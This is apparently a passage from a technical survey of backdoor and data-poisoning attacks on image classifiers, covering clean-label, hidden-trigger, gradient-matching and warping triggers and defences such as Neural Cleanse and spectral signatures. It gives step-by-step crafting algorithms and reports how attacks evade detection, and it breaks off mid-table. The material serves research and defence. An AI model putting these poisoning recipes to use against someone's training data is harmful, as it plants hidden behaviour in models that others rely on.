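Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of clean and poisoned images, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. The condition requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart when the share is 5%, and about $8\sigma$ apart when it is 10%. It is sufficient but not necessary. In the least successful of the main CIFAR-10 tests, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, yet the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining.

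### How much depends on one shared pattern

Li, Li and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse, SentiNet, STRIP and pruning succeed because triggers are shared. In their introduction they apply this argument to all the mainstream defences, but in their detailed discussion they write "mostly". The argument is stronger for some of the four methods than for others.

Neural Cleanse assumes a shared trigger because its formula requires one patch to work on every image. SentiNet also needs a trigger that works when the defender moves it to another picture. STRIP needs a trigger that keeps working after another picture is laid over it, but it never compares two triggered images, so the trigger doesn't have to be shared. A trigger tied closely to one image may well stop working when blended, but a sample-specific trigger that tolerated blending would still produce the low entropy that STRIP looks for.

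Pruning depends less clearly on a shared trigger. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that a few separate neurons can recognise a shared pattern because it is simple, and that this "may not hold" for more complicated triggers. But the attack by Liu and colleagues evaded pruning with an ordinary shared trigger, so pruning's success depends on whether the backdoor has its own neurons.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures instead assume that poisoned images lie apart from clean ones in feature space. The condition proved by Tran and colleagues is not stated in terms of pixels. Images with different triggers could satisfy it if the network represented them similarly, which is plausible because it has learned to give them all the same label. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) describes spectral signatures as relying on a shared feature among the poisoned images, a weaker requirement than a shared pattern.

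Activation clustering may not need a shared trigger. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suspect that a poisoned stop sign labelled "speed limit" stands out because it still looks like a stop sign. In their experiments, the poisoned digits lay close to clean images of the digit they really showed. Wrong labels could therefore expose an attack even if every poisoned image had a different trigger.

Li, Li and colleagues do not discuss activation clustering. They tested spectral signatures, which gave clean images unexpectedly high scores under their attack, but their argument about shared patterns does not explain this result. A shared trigger can also evade both methods if its features blend in with those of clean images. Qi and colleagues aimed for this in their 2022 attack, which masks half of the trigger during training.

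| Method | Training set needed | Access to the model | Clean images needed | What has to be true of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | Gradients | Yes | One small pattern works on all images |
| STRIP | No | Outputs only | Yes | It works under a superimposed image |
| SentiNet | No | Gradients | Yes | It is compact and works on other images |
| Fine-pruning | No | Neurons and weights | Yes | It uses neurons that clean images do not |
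| Activation clustering | Yes | Last hidden layer | No | Poisoned images form their own cluster |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | A late layer | No | Poisoned images have different average features |

Someone who downloads a finished model can use only the first four.

### Searching for more than patches

A defender can reconstruct only the kinds of trigger that the search allows for. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that earlier methods looked for a fixed pattern of pixels and missed triggers such as a change of image style. The size of a reconstructed trigger can also fail to reveal a backdoor. For WaNet's warping trigger, *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports small reconstructed triggers for both clean and backdoored pairs of classes.

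*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers using several templates, including patches, blended patterns, warps and faint noise. The defender needs a few clean images and the model's outputs, but no gradients or training data. The search starts from a random trigger, makes a small change, such as moving a patch or altering a pixel, and keeps the change if the trigger works better. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that makes the trigger worse, to avoid getting stuck.

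The attack success rate is a poor guide for such small steps, because most of them do not change the class of any image. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smooth version:

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of clean images, $\delta(x)$ is the probability of the target label minus that of the most likely other label, and $\lambda$ sets how sensitive the score is. A high score suggests a backdoor, even if no single class stands out from the others.

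This search also found backdoors whose triggers differ from image to image. Models backdoored with the LIRA attack, which computes separate noise for each image, also responded to one fixed noise pattern. Popovic and colleagues call such patterns a by-product of training. A model can therefore have a shared trigger that the attacker never intended, which weakens the argument that sample-specific triggers leave nothing for a search to find.

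Every LIRA model scored higher than every clean one, but a developer who has only one model to test needs a fixed threshold. On CIFAR-10, the LIRA models with a single target label averaged 75.0%, against 15.8% for clean models. The 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues used for warped triggers would have missed at least some of these LIRA models.

In a comparison on CIFAR-10, DeBackdoor detected every model whose trigger was an image filter, while Neural Cleanse detected 13% and STRIP 10%. For patches that worked on only one source class, DeBackdoor detected 88%, Neural Cleanse 7% and STRIP 0%. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures in this comparison from an earlier paper. They liken DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a suitable template. They tested it on eight attacks, but not on the steganographic one by Li, Li and colleagues.

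## Poisoned images that keep their correct labels

Wrong labels can give an attack away even when nobody can see the trigger. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 *BadNets*-style images in a training set of 50,000. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss of every image in the poisoned set. Images with wrong labels tend to have a high loss, and about 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned. Anyone looking through those 300 could see that the poisoned images had wrong labels. A large training set therefore does little to protect the attacker, because a simple filter can reduce the number of images people need to inspect.

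A clean-label attack leaves no such mistakes to find. If the target label is "bird", every poisoned image shows a bird.

### Why stamping a correctly labelled image usually fails

Simply stamping a patch on some pictures of birds and keeping their correct labels rarely works as an attack. In *BadNets*, a model learns the patch because it helps predict the wrong labels. When a stamped picture of a bird is labelled "bird", recognising the bird is enough to predict the label, so training puts little weight on the patch.

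Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is $-\ln p$ for an image whose labelled class gets probability $p$. In each training step, the image pushes that class's score up in proportion to $1-p$. If the model gives a stamped bird a 99% probability of being a bird, the push is 0.01. If it gives a stamped dog labelled "bird" a 2% probability of being a bird, the push is 0.98, which is 98 times as strong.

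Tsipras and colleagues stamped a trigger on 1,250 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the target class and left their labels correct, but the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. With wrong labels, about 75 images were enough.

They altered the poisoned pictures to make the bird harder to recognise, so the easiest way for the model to fit the label is to respond to the patch. The alterations have to be small, or people would doubt the label.

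### Two ways to make an image harder to classify

One method uses a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images. Its generator $G$ turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Nearby vectors give similar pictures, so moving gradually from one vector to another can change a picture of a frog into one of a horse through fairly plausible stages. Averaging the pixels of the two pictures would instead show the frog and the horse on top of each other.

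Let $x_1$ be a picture from the target class and $x_2$ a picture from another class. The attacker first searches for the latent vectors that reproduce them best:

$$z_i = \arg\min_{z}\,\lVert x_i - G(z)\rVert_2$$

The attacker then mixes the two vectors and generates a new picture:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)z_1 + \tau z_2\big)$$

At $\tau = 0$ the new picture is an approximate copy of the target-class picture, and at $\tau = 1$ it is a copy of the other one. The formula printed in the paper swaps $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, but the example pictures and experimental values only make sense in the form used here. The attacker adds the trigger to the new picture and gives it the label of $x_1$.

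The other method uses adversarial perturbations. The attacker applies them to training images instead of test images, before adding the trigger:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

This is the picture with the highest loss among all those within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. The attacker finds it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves the picture back within the allowed distance whenever it exceeds it. The weights $\theta$ belong to a model that the attacker has trained separately, because the victim's model does not exist yet. This model can stand in for the victim's because a perturbation that causes errors in one model often causes errors in others.

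Larger changes made the attack stronger but the labels less believable. Tsipras and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.2$ for the generative method and an $L_2$ distance of 300 for the adversarial one, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A distance of 300 is a change of about 5 steps per value if it is spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image. They judged that all the images they inspected at these settings still matched their labels, but did not test this with outside viewers.

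With 75 adversarially altered images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole training set), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. The model's accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change, except when every image in the target class was poisoned. The model then relied so completely on the trigger that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was missing.

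Adversarial perturbations worked better than the generative method, especially when larger changes were allowed. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the generated images were too blurry, since a model can learn to use the trigger when a picture contains little else but still ignore it on a sharp photograph of a dog. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn to rely on the trigger even when other features point to a different class. An experiment with random noise fits this explanation, as a little noise in the poisoned images generally strengthened the attack, but enough noise to destroy the picture weakened it.

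The researchers also checked whether the model depended on the trigger. Throughout training, the poisoned images had losses as low as those of clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high. The model had therefore learned the trigger rather than the altered birds or cars.

### A fainter trigger in all four corners

The first experiments used a black-and-white pattern of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner, which is easy to see. For a fainter version, the attacker adds a fixed amount, called the amplitude, to the pixels where the pattern is white and subtracts it where the pattern is black. An amplitude of 16 changes a pixel value of 100 to 116 or 84. An amplitude of 255 changes it to 255 or 0 after clipping to the valid range, which reproduces the original pattern.

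The fainter trigger needed more poisoned images. For the class "dog", 75 images were too few at reduced amplitudes, but 300 were enough. As with Chen's blended triggers, the attacker can also use a faint pattern in training and a strong one at test time. Whenever the faint trigger had a success rate above 20%, using the full pattern on test images raised the rate to almost 100%.

Developers often train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of their images, which is called data augmentation. Augmentation made the trigger in one corner almost useless, because a crop can cut it off and a flip can move it. Tsipras and colleagues therefore put mirrored copies of the pattern in all four corners. With this trigger, augmentation helped the attacker, perhaps because it makes the normal content harder to learn. The complete attack, with augmentation and an amplitude of 16, succeeded with at least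 300 poisoned images.

In most of these experiments, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had similar data. When the researchers computed the perturbations on a different kind of network, trained on a different dataset, the attack weakened but still worked much better than plain stamping.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training images

In the label-consistent attack, every poisoned image contains a faint copy of the trigger. Saha and colleagues removed the trigger from the training images entirely, yet the victim's model still responds to it after training.

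Their attacker wants pictures from one source class, such as slot machines, to be classified as one target class, such as Australian terriers. The victim starts from a public network and retrains its last layer to tell the two apart. The attacker takes a terrier picture $t$ and a slot-machine picture $\tilde{s}$ that carries the trigger, and looks for a poisoned image $z$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{z}\;\lVert f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z - t\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

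Here $f$ gives the features the public network computes for an image. The condition on the right keeps every colour value within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the terrier picture, so people see a terrier and "terrier" is the correct label. Minimising the objective brings the image's features close to those of a slot machine picture with the trigger.

A made-up example with two features shows why this works. Suppose clean slot machines lie near $(-5, 0)$ in feature space and clean terriers near $(5, 0)$. The second feature responds to the trigger, so slot machines with the trigger lie near $(-3, 4)$. A classifier trained on clean images can use the first feature alone. It gives triggered slot machines a score of −3 and classifies them correctly.

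The attacker now adds poisoned terriers whose features also lie near $(-3, 4)$. To classify these as terriers, the last layer has to use the second feature. If it computes the score as the first feature plus twice the second, clean slot machines still score −5 and clean terriers 5, but any image near $(-3, 4)$ now scores about 5 as well. The model therefore classifies triggered slot machines as terriers, although none of them was in the training set.

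### The algorithm, step by step

One poisoned image made from one pair of pictures might fool the model only for that slot machine, with the trigger in exactly that place. Saha and colleagues wanted the attack to work on new pictures and with the trigger anywhere in the image. They therefore optimised $K$ poisoned images together:

1. Choose $K$ random pictures $t_k$ from the target class and use them as the starting versions of the poisoned images $z_k$.
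2. Choose $K$ random pictures from the source class and paste the trigger at a random place in each.
3. Pair every poisoned image with a different triggered picture that is close to it in feature space. To do this quickly, go through the poisoned images one at a time, take the nearest triggered picture that is still free, and remove the pair.
4. Change the poisoned images slightly to reduce the total squared distance between the pairs in feature space. If a colour value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ away from its value in $t_k$, move it back to the limit.
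5. Return to step 2 and continue until the total distance is small.

For example, if a pixel's original value is 120 and $\varepsilon$ is 16, step 4 changes 141 back to 136. Using new source pictures and trigger positions in every round stops the poisoned images from fitting one particular picture. The one-to-one pairing spreads the poisoned images over the whole group of triggered pictures. Without it, many of them might move towards the same few.

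### How well the hidden trigger worked

The main experiments used AlexNet, an early image network, and ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, the researchers had 200 images for making poisons, 800 for training the two-class model and 100 for testing it. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, and the trigger was a random coloured patch of 30 by 30 pixels, less than 2% of the area. With $\varepsilon = 16$, the researchers generated 400 poisoned images, kept the 100 that matched best in feature space, and added them to the 800 clean target images. Making 100 poisoned images took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

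The poisoned model classified 98.2% of clean images correctly, against 99.3% for a clean model. On source images with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 43.7%. With only two classes, every error on these images gives the target label, so the attack success rate was 56.3%. A clean model still classified 98.7% of the triggered images correctly, which rules out the patch covering the object as the cause of the drop.

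A success rate of 56.3% is low compared with most attacks discussed so far, but hiding the trigger was not the main reason. An ordinary *BadNets* attack, with visible patches and wrong labels, did about as well in the same setting. Accuracy on triggered source images, where lower is better for the attacker, was:

| Poisoned images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 55.5% | 42.4% | 27.0% | 22.3% |
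| Hidden trigger | 60.5% | 43.7% | 30.0% | 21.4% |

The size of the trigger mattered much more than $\varepsilon$. A patch of 15 by 15 pixels left accuracy at 63.0%, and one of 60 by 60 reduced it to 11.8%. Changing $\varepsilon$ to 8 or 32 shifted accuracy by less than 3 points. The results also varied between pairs of classes, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, the success rate was 69.3% for one chosen source class. When the trigger had to work on every class, the rate fell to 30.7%, compared with 5% by chance. Images from 19 classes differ so much that a small set of poisoned images cannot easily represent all of them in feature space.

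Saha and colleagues then tested spectral signatures, a defence that removes images with unusual features. They specified which class was poisoned and let the defence remove 135 of the 900 images. It removed none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. They attribute this to the lack of separation between clean and poisoned images. But removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so the defence did worse than chance in most pairs. The poisoned images must have been closer to the class average, along the direction the defence examined, than many of the clean images.

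### What the attacker has to know

The trigger is a patch that first becomes visible when the attacker uses it, after the model is already in use. Saha and colleagues accept this visibility because a patch is easier to apply in practice than a change to every pixel.

A more serious limit is that the attack depends on the victim's feature extractor. Another network may extract the features of an ordinary terrier from a poisoned one, in which case training on that image does not teach the network to respond to the trigger. Even with the same network, retraining more layers weakens the attack. In a version that matched features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer to 64.6% when the victim retrained the last three.

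Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested both clean-label attacks independently. They first re-created the original experiments on CIFAR-10 and then ran a standard test, with randomly chosen classes, data augmentation and a limit of 8 steps on any change to a training image. The success rates were:

| | Label-consistent | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
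| Original setting, re-created | 86% | 69% |
| Last layer retrained, network known | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Last layer retrained, network unknown | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Whole network trained from scratch | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The standard test is strict because its limit also applies to the patch in the label-consistent attack, so the trigger had at most half the amplitude of the faintest one that Tsipras and his co-authors tried. But the attacks also lost much of their strength when Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one condition at a time. Replacing AlexNet with the more modern ResNet-18, for instance, reduced the hidden-trigger attack's success rate to 18%. They also point out that the original CIFAR-10 experiments used the same dataset for pre-training and fine-tuning, which a real victim would have little reason to do.

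### Matching gradients instead of features

In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), Souri, Fowl and colleagues wanted a hidden trigger that works when the victim trains a whole network from scratch. The network's features change throughout such training, so the attacker has no fixed feature space to target.

The attacker's problem then has two levels. Let $\delta_i$ be the small change to training image $x_i$, which is zero for every image that the attacker leaves alone. The attacker wants to solve

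$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+p;\,\theta(\delta)),\, y_t\big)\Big]
\quad\text{where}\quad
\theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\, y_i\big).$$

The formula on the right describes ordinary training on the altered images with their correct labels $y_i$. The formula on the left measures how badly the trained model fails to assign the target label $y_t$ to source images $x$ with the trigger $p$. Solving this problem exactly would require working out how each pixel affects an entire training run, which is not feasible for a deep network.

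Souri and colleagues looked at single training steps instead. A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the training loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the poisoned images produce the same gradient as triggered source images with the target label would, then learning the poisoned images also teaches the model the backdoor. The attacker therefore adjusts the $\delta_i$ to minimise

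$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\rVert}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss of the poisoned images with their correct labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the average loss of triggered source images with the target label. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If a model has two weights and the gradients are $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, the cosine is $24/25$ and $\mathcal{A}$ is 0.04. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the poisoned images then lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ by about $24\eta$. The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(4, -3)$ are at right angles, so $\mathcal{A}$ would be 1 and the same step would have almost no effect on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.

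To compute these gradients, the attacker trains a stand-in for the victim's model on clean data. Two additions made the method much more effective. The attacker poisons the target-class images with the largest gradients, because they influence training most. The attacker also retrains the stand-in on the poisoned images several times while crafting them, because the victim's model will learn from poisoned data and its gradients will differ from those of a clean model. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 34.0% with neither addition, 63.5% with image selection alone, 59.4% with retraining alone and 85.3% with both.

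These figures are for ResNet-18 with 1% of the training set poisoned and changes of at most 16 steps. The model's accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.15 points. A separate comparison under the same limits averaged results over three architectures. Sleeper Agent reached 80.5%, the hidden-trigger attack 4.1% and the label-consistent attack 3.7%.

The attacker no longer needs the victim's network, but guessing its architecture correctly still helps. Poisoned images made with one ResNet-18 had a success rate of about 30% on other architectures. Using several different networks as stand-ins raised this to between 42% and 70%, depending on the victim's network. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned, the success rate was 44%. Limiting changes to at most 8 steps lowered the CIFAR-10 rate from 85.3% to 37.3%. Souri and colleagues also warn that the attack may work on almost every image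 for one pair of classes and on few for another.

Of the defences they tested, spectral signatures lowered the attack's success rate to 37.2%. Activation clustering lowered it to 15.2%, but also cut the model's accuracy from 92% to 72%. Neural Cleanse never flagged the target class, but this may be because the backdoor was meant for a single source class rather than because the trigger was hidden.

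### Choosing hard images and distinctive patterns

Later researchers looked for simpler ways to make the model learn the trigger. Some images are hard to classify even before they are altered, and an attacker can choose to poison those. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) takes this approach and lists three earlier ways to find hard images: a high loss, a large gradient, or many "forgetting events". A forgetting event occurs when a model that has classified an image correctly gets it wrong later in training.

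In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) also considered which wrong classes the model assigns to an image, and preferred images that it mistakes for many different classes. They stamped a *BadNets* patch on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the correct labels. The attack succeeded 37.2% of the time with randomly chosen images, 71.7% with the images that had the most forgetting events, and 82.1% with images chosen by their own method.

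The choice of images can also help hide the trigger. Wu and colleagues put a black patch on pictures that are already dark in that place. For blended triggers, they used blend ratios of 0.2 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.3 for blue, instead of 0.2 for all three, because people notice changes in blue less.

An attacker can also compute a trigger pattern that models learn easily, as in Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023 whose trigger covers the whole image. According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, the attacker does not need to know the victim's training set. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which presents a method for finding and removing backdoors, reports that none of the techniques it tested could identify the target label of a Narcissus attack, but that its own method could remove the backdoor once the defender knew the label. Tajalli and colleagues rate clean-label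 attacks low for the traces they leave in a model's weights but high for the changes they make to the images.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, found a pattern that needs no computation at all. They reasoned that a trigger is easiest to learn if it differs as much as possible from the ordinary variation between photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so they looked for the pattern $g$, with values between −1 and 1, that maximises

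$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2 + \beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum covers all pairs of neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each pair contributes most when one value is 1 and the other −1, so the solution is a checkerboard with squares of a single pixel. At a strength of 10 steps, a row of pixels with values 100, 104, 108 and 112 becomes 110, 94, 118 and 102.

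On CIFAR-10, adding this pattern to 20 correctly labelled images gave a success rate of 95.7%, and adding it to a single image gave 74.4%. Random noise of the same strength reached 0.6%, and a checkerboard with squares of 2 by 2 pixels reached 33.9%. The rule that stamping correctly labelled images fails therefore doesn't hold for every stamp. With 20 images, the label-consistent attack and Sleeper Agent both stayed below 1%, but their designers had used hundreds.

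The checkerboard is also faint when the attacker uses it, so neither the label nor a visible patch reveals the attack. However, its fine detail makes it vulnerable to blurring, and blurring the images strongly enough brought the success rate on CIFAR-10 close to zero. Yang and colleagues reached 51% to 71% on blurred images by using the 2 by 2 squares and 100 poisoned images. The attack was also weaker on transformers, a newer type of network, and reached 35.8% on ViT-Small with 20 poisoned images. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, reaching 83.8% required poisoning 40% of the target class.

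### Poisoning images made by a generator

Developers with few photographs sometimes use an image generator to produce more, which gives an attacker another place to insert poisoned images. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label attacks work badly in this setting. COMBAT, which trains a network to produce the trigger, succeeded on average 22.7% of the time across six small datasets of ordinary images, and 7.9% of the time when the training set also included generated images.

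Their explanation resembles the one that Tsipras and his co-authors gave in 2019. A trigger works better if it makes a clean model less confident of the correct class, because the poisoned image is then harder to learn without the trigger. On a small ImageNet dataset, the clean model's average confidence was 0.33 for ordinary images with a trigger and 0.45 for generated ones. This can only be part of the explanation, because on a dataset of pets the two values were 0.29 and 0.30, yet COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.1% to 4.4%.

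Their own attack, InvLBA, places the trigger inside the generator. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, can produce a variant of a photograph by encoding it as a latent vector, adding noise, and then removing the noise in many small steps. Partway through, the attacker changes the noisy vector $\mathbf{z}_t$ to

$$\mathbf{z}_t' = (1+w)\,\mathbf{z}_t + b.$$

The same $w$ and $b$ apply to every poisoned image. The attacker trains them on the original photographs until a separate classifier assigns the resulting images the target label. Running all the remaining steps each time would make this training impractical, so the attacker estimates the finished image from $\mathbf{z}_t'$ in one step.

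To make the poisoned images, the attacker limits how far $\mathbf{z}_t'$ can move from $\mathbf{z}_t$ and lets the generator complete the remaining steps, which makes the trigger less visible. The attacker poisons only images of the target class, so their labels remain correct.

The success rate averaged 71.7% over the six datasets when 20% of the target class was poisoned. It ranged from 98.3% on a reduced version of CIFAR-10 to 39.9% on a dataset with 196 kinds of car. The best earlier attack averaged 25.3% without generated images and 18.4% with them. When the victim used a different architecture from the attacker's classifier, the rate was still between 50% and 98%. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of the three datasets tested. A defence that uses another diffusion model to clean the training images lowered the success rates by 16 to 21 points but left them above 50%.

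Xiang and colleagues also asked 20 people to pick out the poisoned image from groups of five. They chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, almost exactly the 80% that random guessing would give. The trigger is a change to a latent vector, so the attacker has to pass each test image through the generator to add it, which takes more work than sticking a patch on an object. The generator turns the same $w$ and $b$ into different pixel changes for different pictures, so the poisoned images do not share a fixed pattern that a defender could recover by averaging them.

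## Warping the image slightly as the trigger

An attacker can create a trigger by moving what is already in a picture, rather than adding a blended pattern, hidden text or adversarial noise. Nguyen and Tran's WaNet does this by bending the whole image slightly and unevenly. They reasoned that people easily notice content that does not belong in a picture but are bad at noticing small changes of shape, while neural networks are good at detecting both.

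Nguyen and Tran chose an elastic warp as the trigger. It stretches some parts of the image and squeezes others, with smooth transitions between them. Rotating or tilting the image would make a poor trigger because it has much the same effect as photographing the scene from another angle, so a clean photograph could contain the trigger by accident.

### Building the warping field

The trigger is a warping field $M$, which holds two numbers for every pixel. They give the horizontal and vertical distance to the place in the original image where the pixel gets its new value. The injection function is

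$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \mathcal{W}(x, M),$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ looks up all the new values. The attacker creates one field at random and uses it for every image, both in training and afterwards:

1. Spread a grid of $k$ by $k$ control points evenly over the image and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point.
2. Divide all the numbers by their mean absolute value and multiply them by the strength $s$.
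3. Fill in the field between the control points with bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the grid values.
4. Clip any shift that would point outside the image, because it could leave a suspicious black edge.

In one formula, with $R$ for the random grid, $\uparrow$ for the interpolation and $\phi$ for the clipping,

$$M = \phi\big(\uparrow(s\,\psi(R))\big), \qquad \psi(R) = \frac{R}{\text{mean}\,|R|}.$$

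Suppose the random numbers are 0.9, −0.3, 0.6 and −0.6. Step 2 divides them by their mean absolute value, 0.6, to get 1.5, −0.5, 1 and −1. It then multiplies these by the strength, $s = 0.5$, to get 0.75, −0.25, 0.5 and −0.5. The average size of the shifts at the control points therefore always equals $s$, so a draw of small numbers cannot make the trigger too weak. Nguyen and Tran used $k = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, so 32 numbers determine the whole trigger.

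The shifts usually point to places between pixels. Bilinear sampling then takes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, in which closer pixels count for more. If the field points a quarter of the way from a pixel with value 100 to its neighbour with value 140, the new value is

$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 140 = 110.$$

If both pixels had the value 100, the new value would also be 100. For small shifts, the change at a pixel $p$ is roughly

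$$x'(p) - x(p) \approx M(p)\cdot\nabla x(p),$$

where $\nabla x(p)$ measures how steeply the brightness changes there. The warp therefore alters edges and fine detail but leaves a clear sky almost untouched. The same field changes different pixels in different pictures, so averaging many warped images would not bring out a fixed pattern, as it does with a blended trigger. Whether such a trigger is sample-specific depends on whether one compares the pixel changes or the field, which all the images share.

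### Training on other warps

Nguyen and Tran first trained models in the usual way, on clean images and on warped images with the target label. These models were accurate and the backdoor worked, but Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs a trigger patch from the model, detected it. For the CIFAR-10 class "airplane", Neural Cleanse reconstructed a large, airplane-shaped patch from a clean model and a few scattered dots from the backdoored one.

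They concluded that the model had learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. One possible source is the averaging in bilinear sampling, which slightly blurs the image whatever warping field is used. A model that responds to these artefacts doesn't need to recognise $M$, and a patch that imitates them may be enough to trigger the backdoor.

Their solution was to add a "noise mode", in which the model also sees images with other warps and their correct labels. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker chooses one of three modes at random:

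$$(x, y) \mapsto
\begin{cases}
(x,\; y) & \text{with probability } 0.7\\
(\mathcal{W}(x, M),\; c(y)) & \text{with probability } 0.1\\
(\mathcal{W}(x, M + N),\; y) & \text{with probability } 0.2
\end{cases}$$

$N$ adds a new random number between −1 and 1 to every shift in the field. Out of 1,000 images, about 700 stay unchanged, 100 get the trigger and the attacker's label, and 200 get a different warp and keep their correct label. The attacker therefore alters about 30% of the images, although the poisoning rate would usually be reported as 10%.

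Warped images with a correct label now outnumber those with the attacker's label by two to one. Traces common to all warps no longer help predict the target label, so the model has to distinguish $M$ from other warping fields. In their conference slides, Nguyen and Tran say the noise mode is meant to guarantee the "uniqueness" of the warping field.

However, the other warps, $M + N$, are rough because $N$ is drawn separately for every pixel, while $M$ is smooth because it comes from a coarse grid. A model could pass a test on these warps partly by telling smooth fields from rough ones. Such a model might still respond to a smooth field that the attacker never chose.

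Altering so many images carries little risk here because Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker controls training and delivers a finished model. The warp therefore only has to be invisible when the attacker uses it to trigger the backdoor.

### Results on small images

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They divided the faces into eight classes, one for each combination of three features: heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile. The main attack was all-to-one.

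| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.86% | 99.55% | 98.78% | 99.33% |
| Clean images classified correctly | 99.52% | 94.15% | 98.97% | 78.99% |
| Images with noise warps classified correctly | 98.20% | 93.55% | 98.01% | 76.74% |

The attack worked about equally well with different random warping fields. Across eight fields on CIFAR-10, its success rate averaged 99.40%, with a spread of 0.21 points.

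In an all-to-all attack, where the trigger is meant to shift each class to the next one, the success rate was 95.90% on MNIST, 93.36% on CIFAR-10, 98.31% on GTSRB and 78.58% on CelebA. The low rate on CelebA is little evidence of a weak trigger, because the model has to recognise the original class to give the next one, and it classified only 78.73% of clean faces correctly.

Nguyen and Tran also varied the grid size $k$ and the strength $s$ on CIFAR-10. When either was very small, the attack success rate dropped, because the warped images looked so much like clean ones that the model treated their labels as random mistakes. As either value increased, the success rate rose and then levelled off near 100%. Accuracy on clean images barely changed. Nguyen and Tran judged the warp to be almost invisible for $k$ below 6 and $s$ below 0.75, a range that includes their own settings.

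The researchers then displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 49 of the clean photographs correctly and gave the attacker's label to 48 of the warped ones. The warp can therefore survive being photographed, whereas a trigger hidden in the last bits of each pixel probably would not. But the attacker still had to edit each image before displaying it, rather than change a real object, so this is a weaker kind of physical attack than wearing glasses or putting a sticker on a stop sign.

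### Larger images and weaker attackers

WaNet changes only images and labels, not the loss function, training schedule or architecture. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) points this out and runs WaNet as an ordinary data-poisoning attack, although the original threat model assumes a stronger attacker. But the version in BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor code, warps images batch by batch while the model trains (*attack.Wanet*), whereas someone who only supplies a dataset has to decide in advance which images to warp.

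On larger images, the original settings failed. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* used photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from 30 ImageNet classes. With the noise mode switched off and the strength raised to 1, the attack success rates were:

| Grid size $k$ | 4 | 32 | 128 | 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
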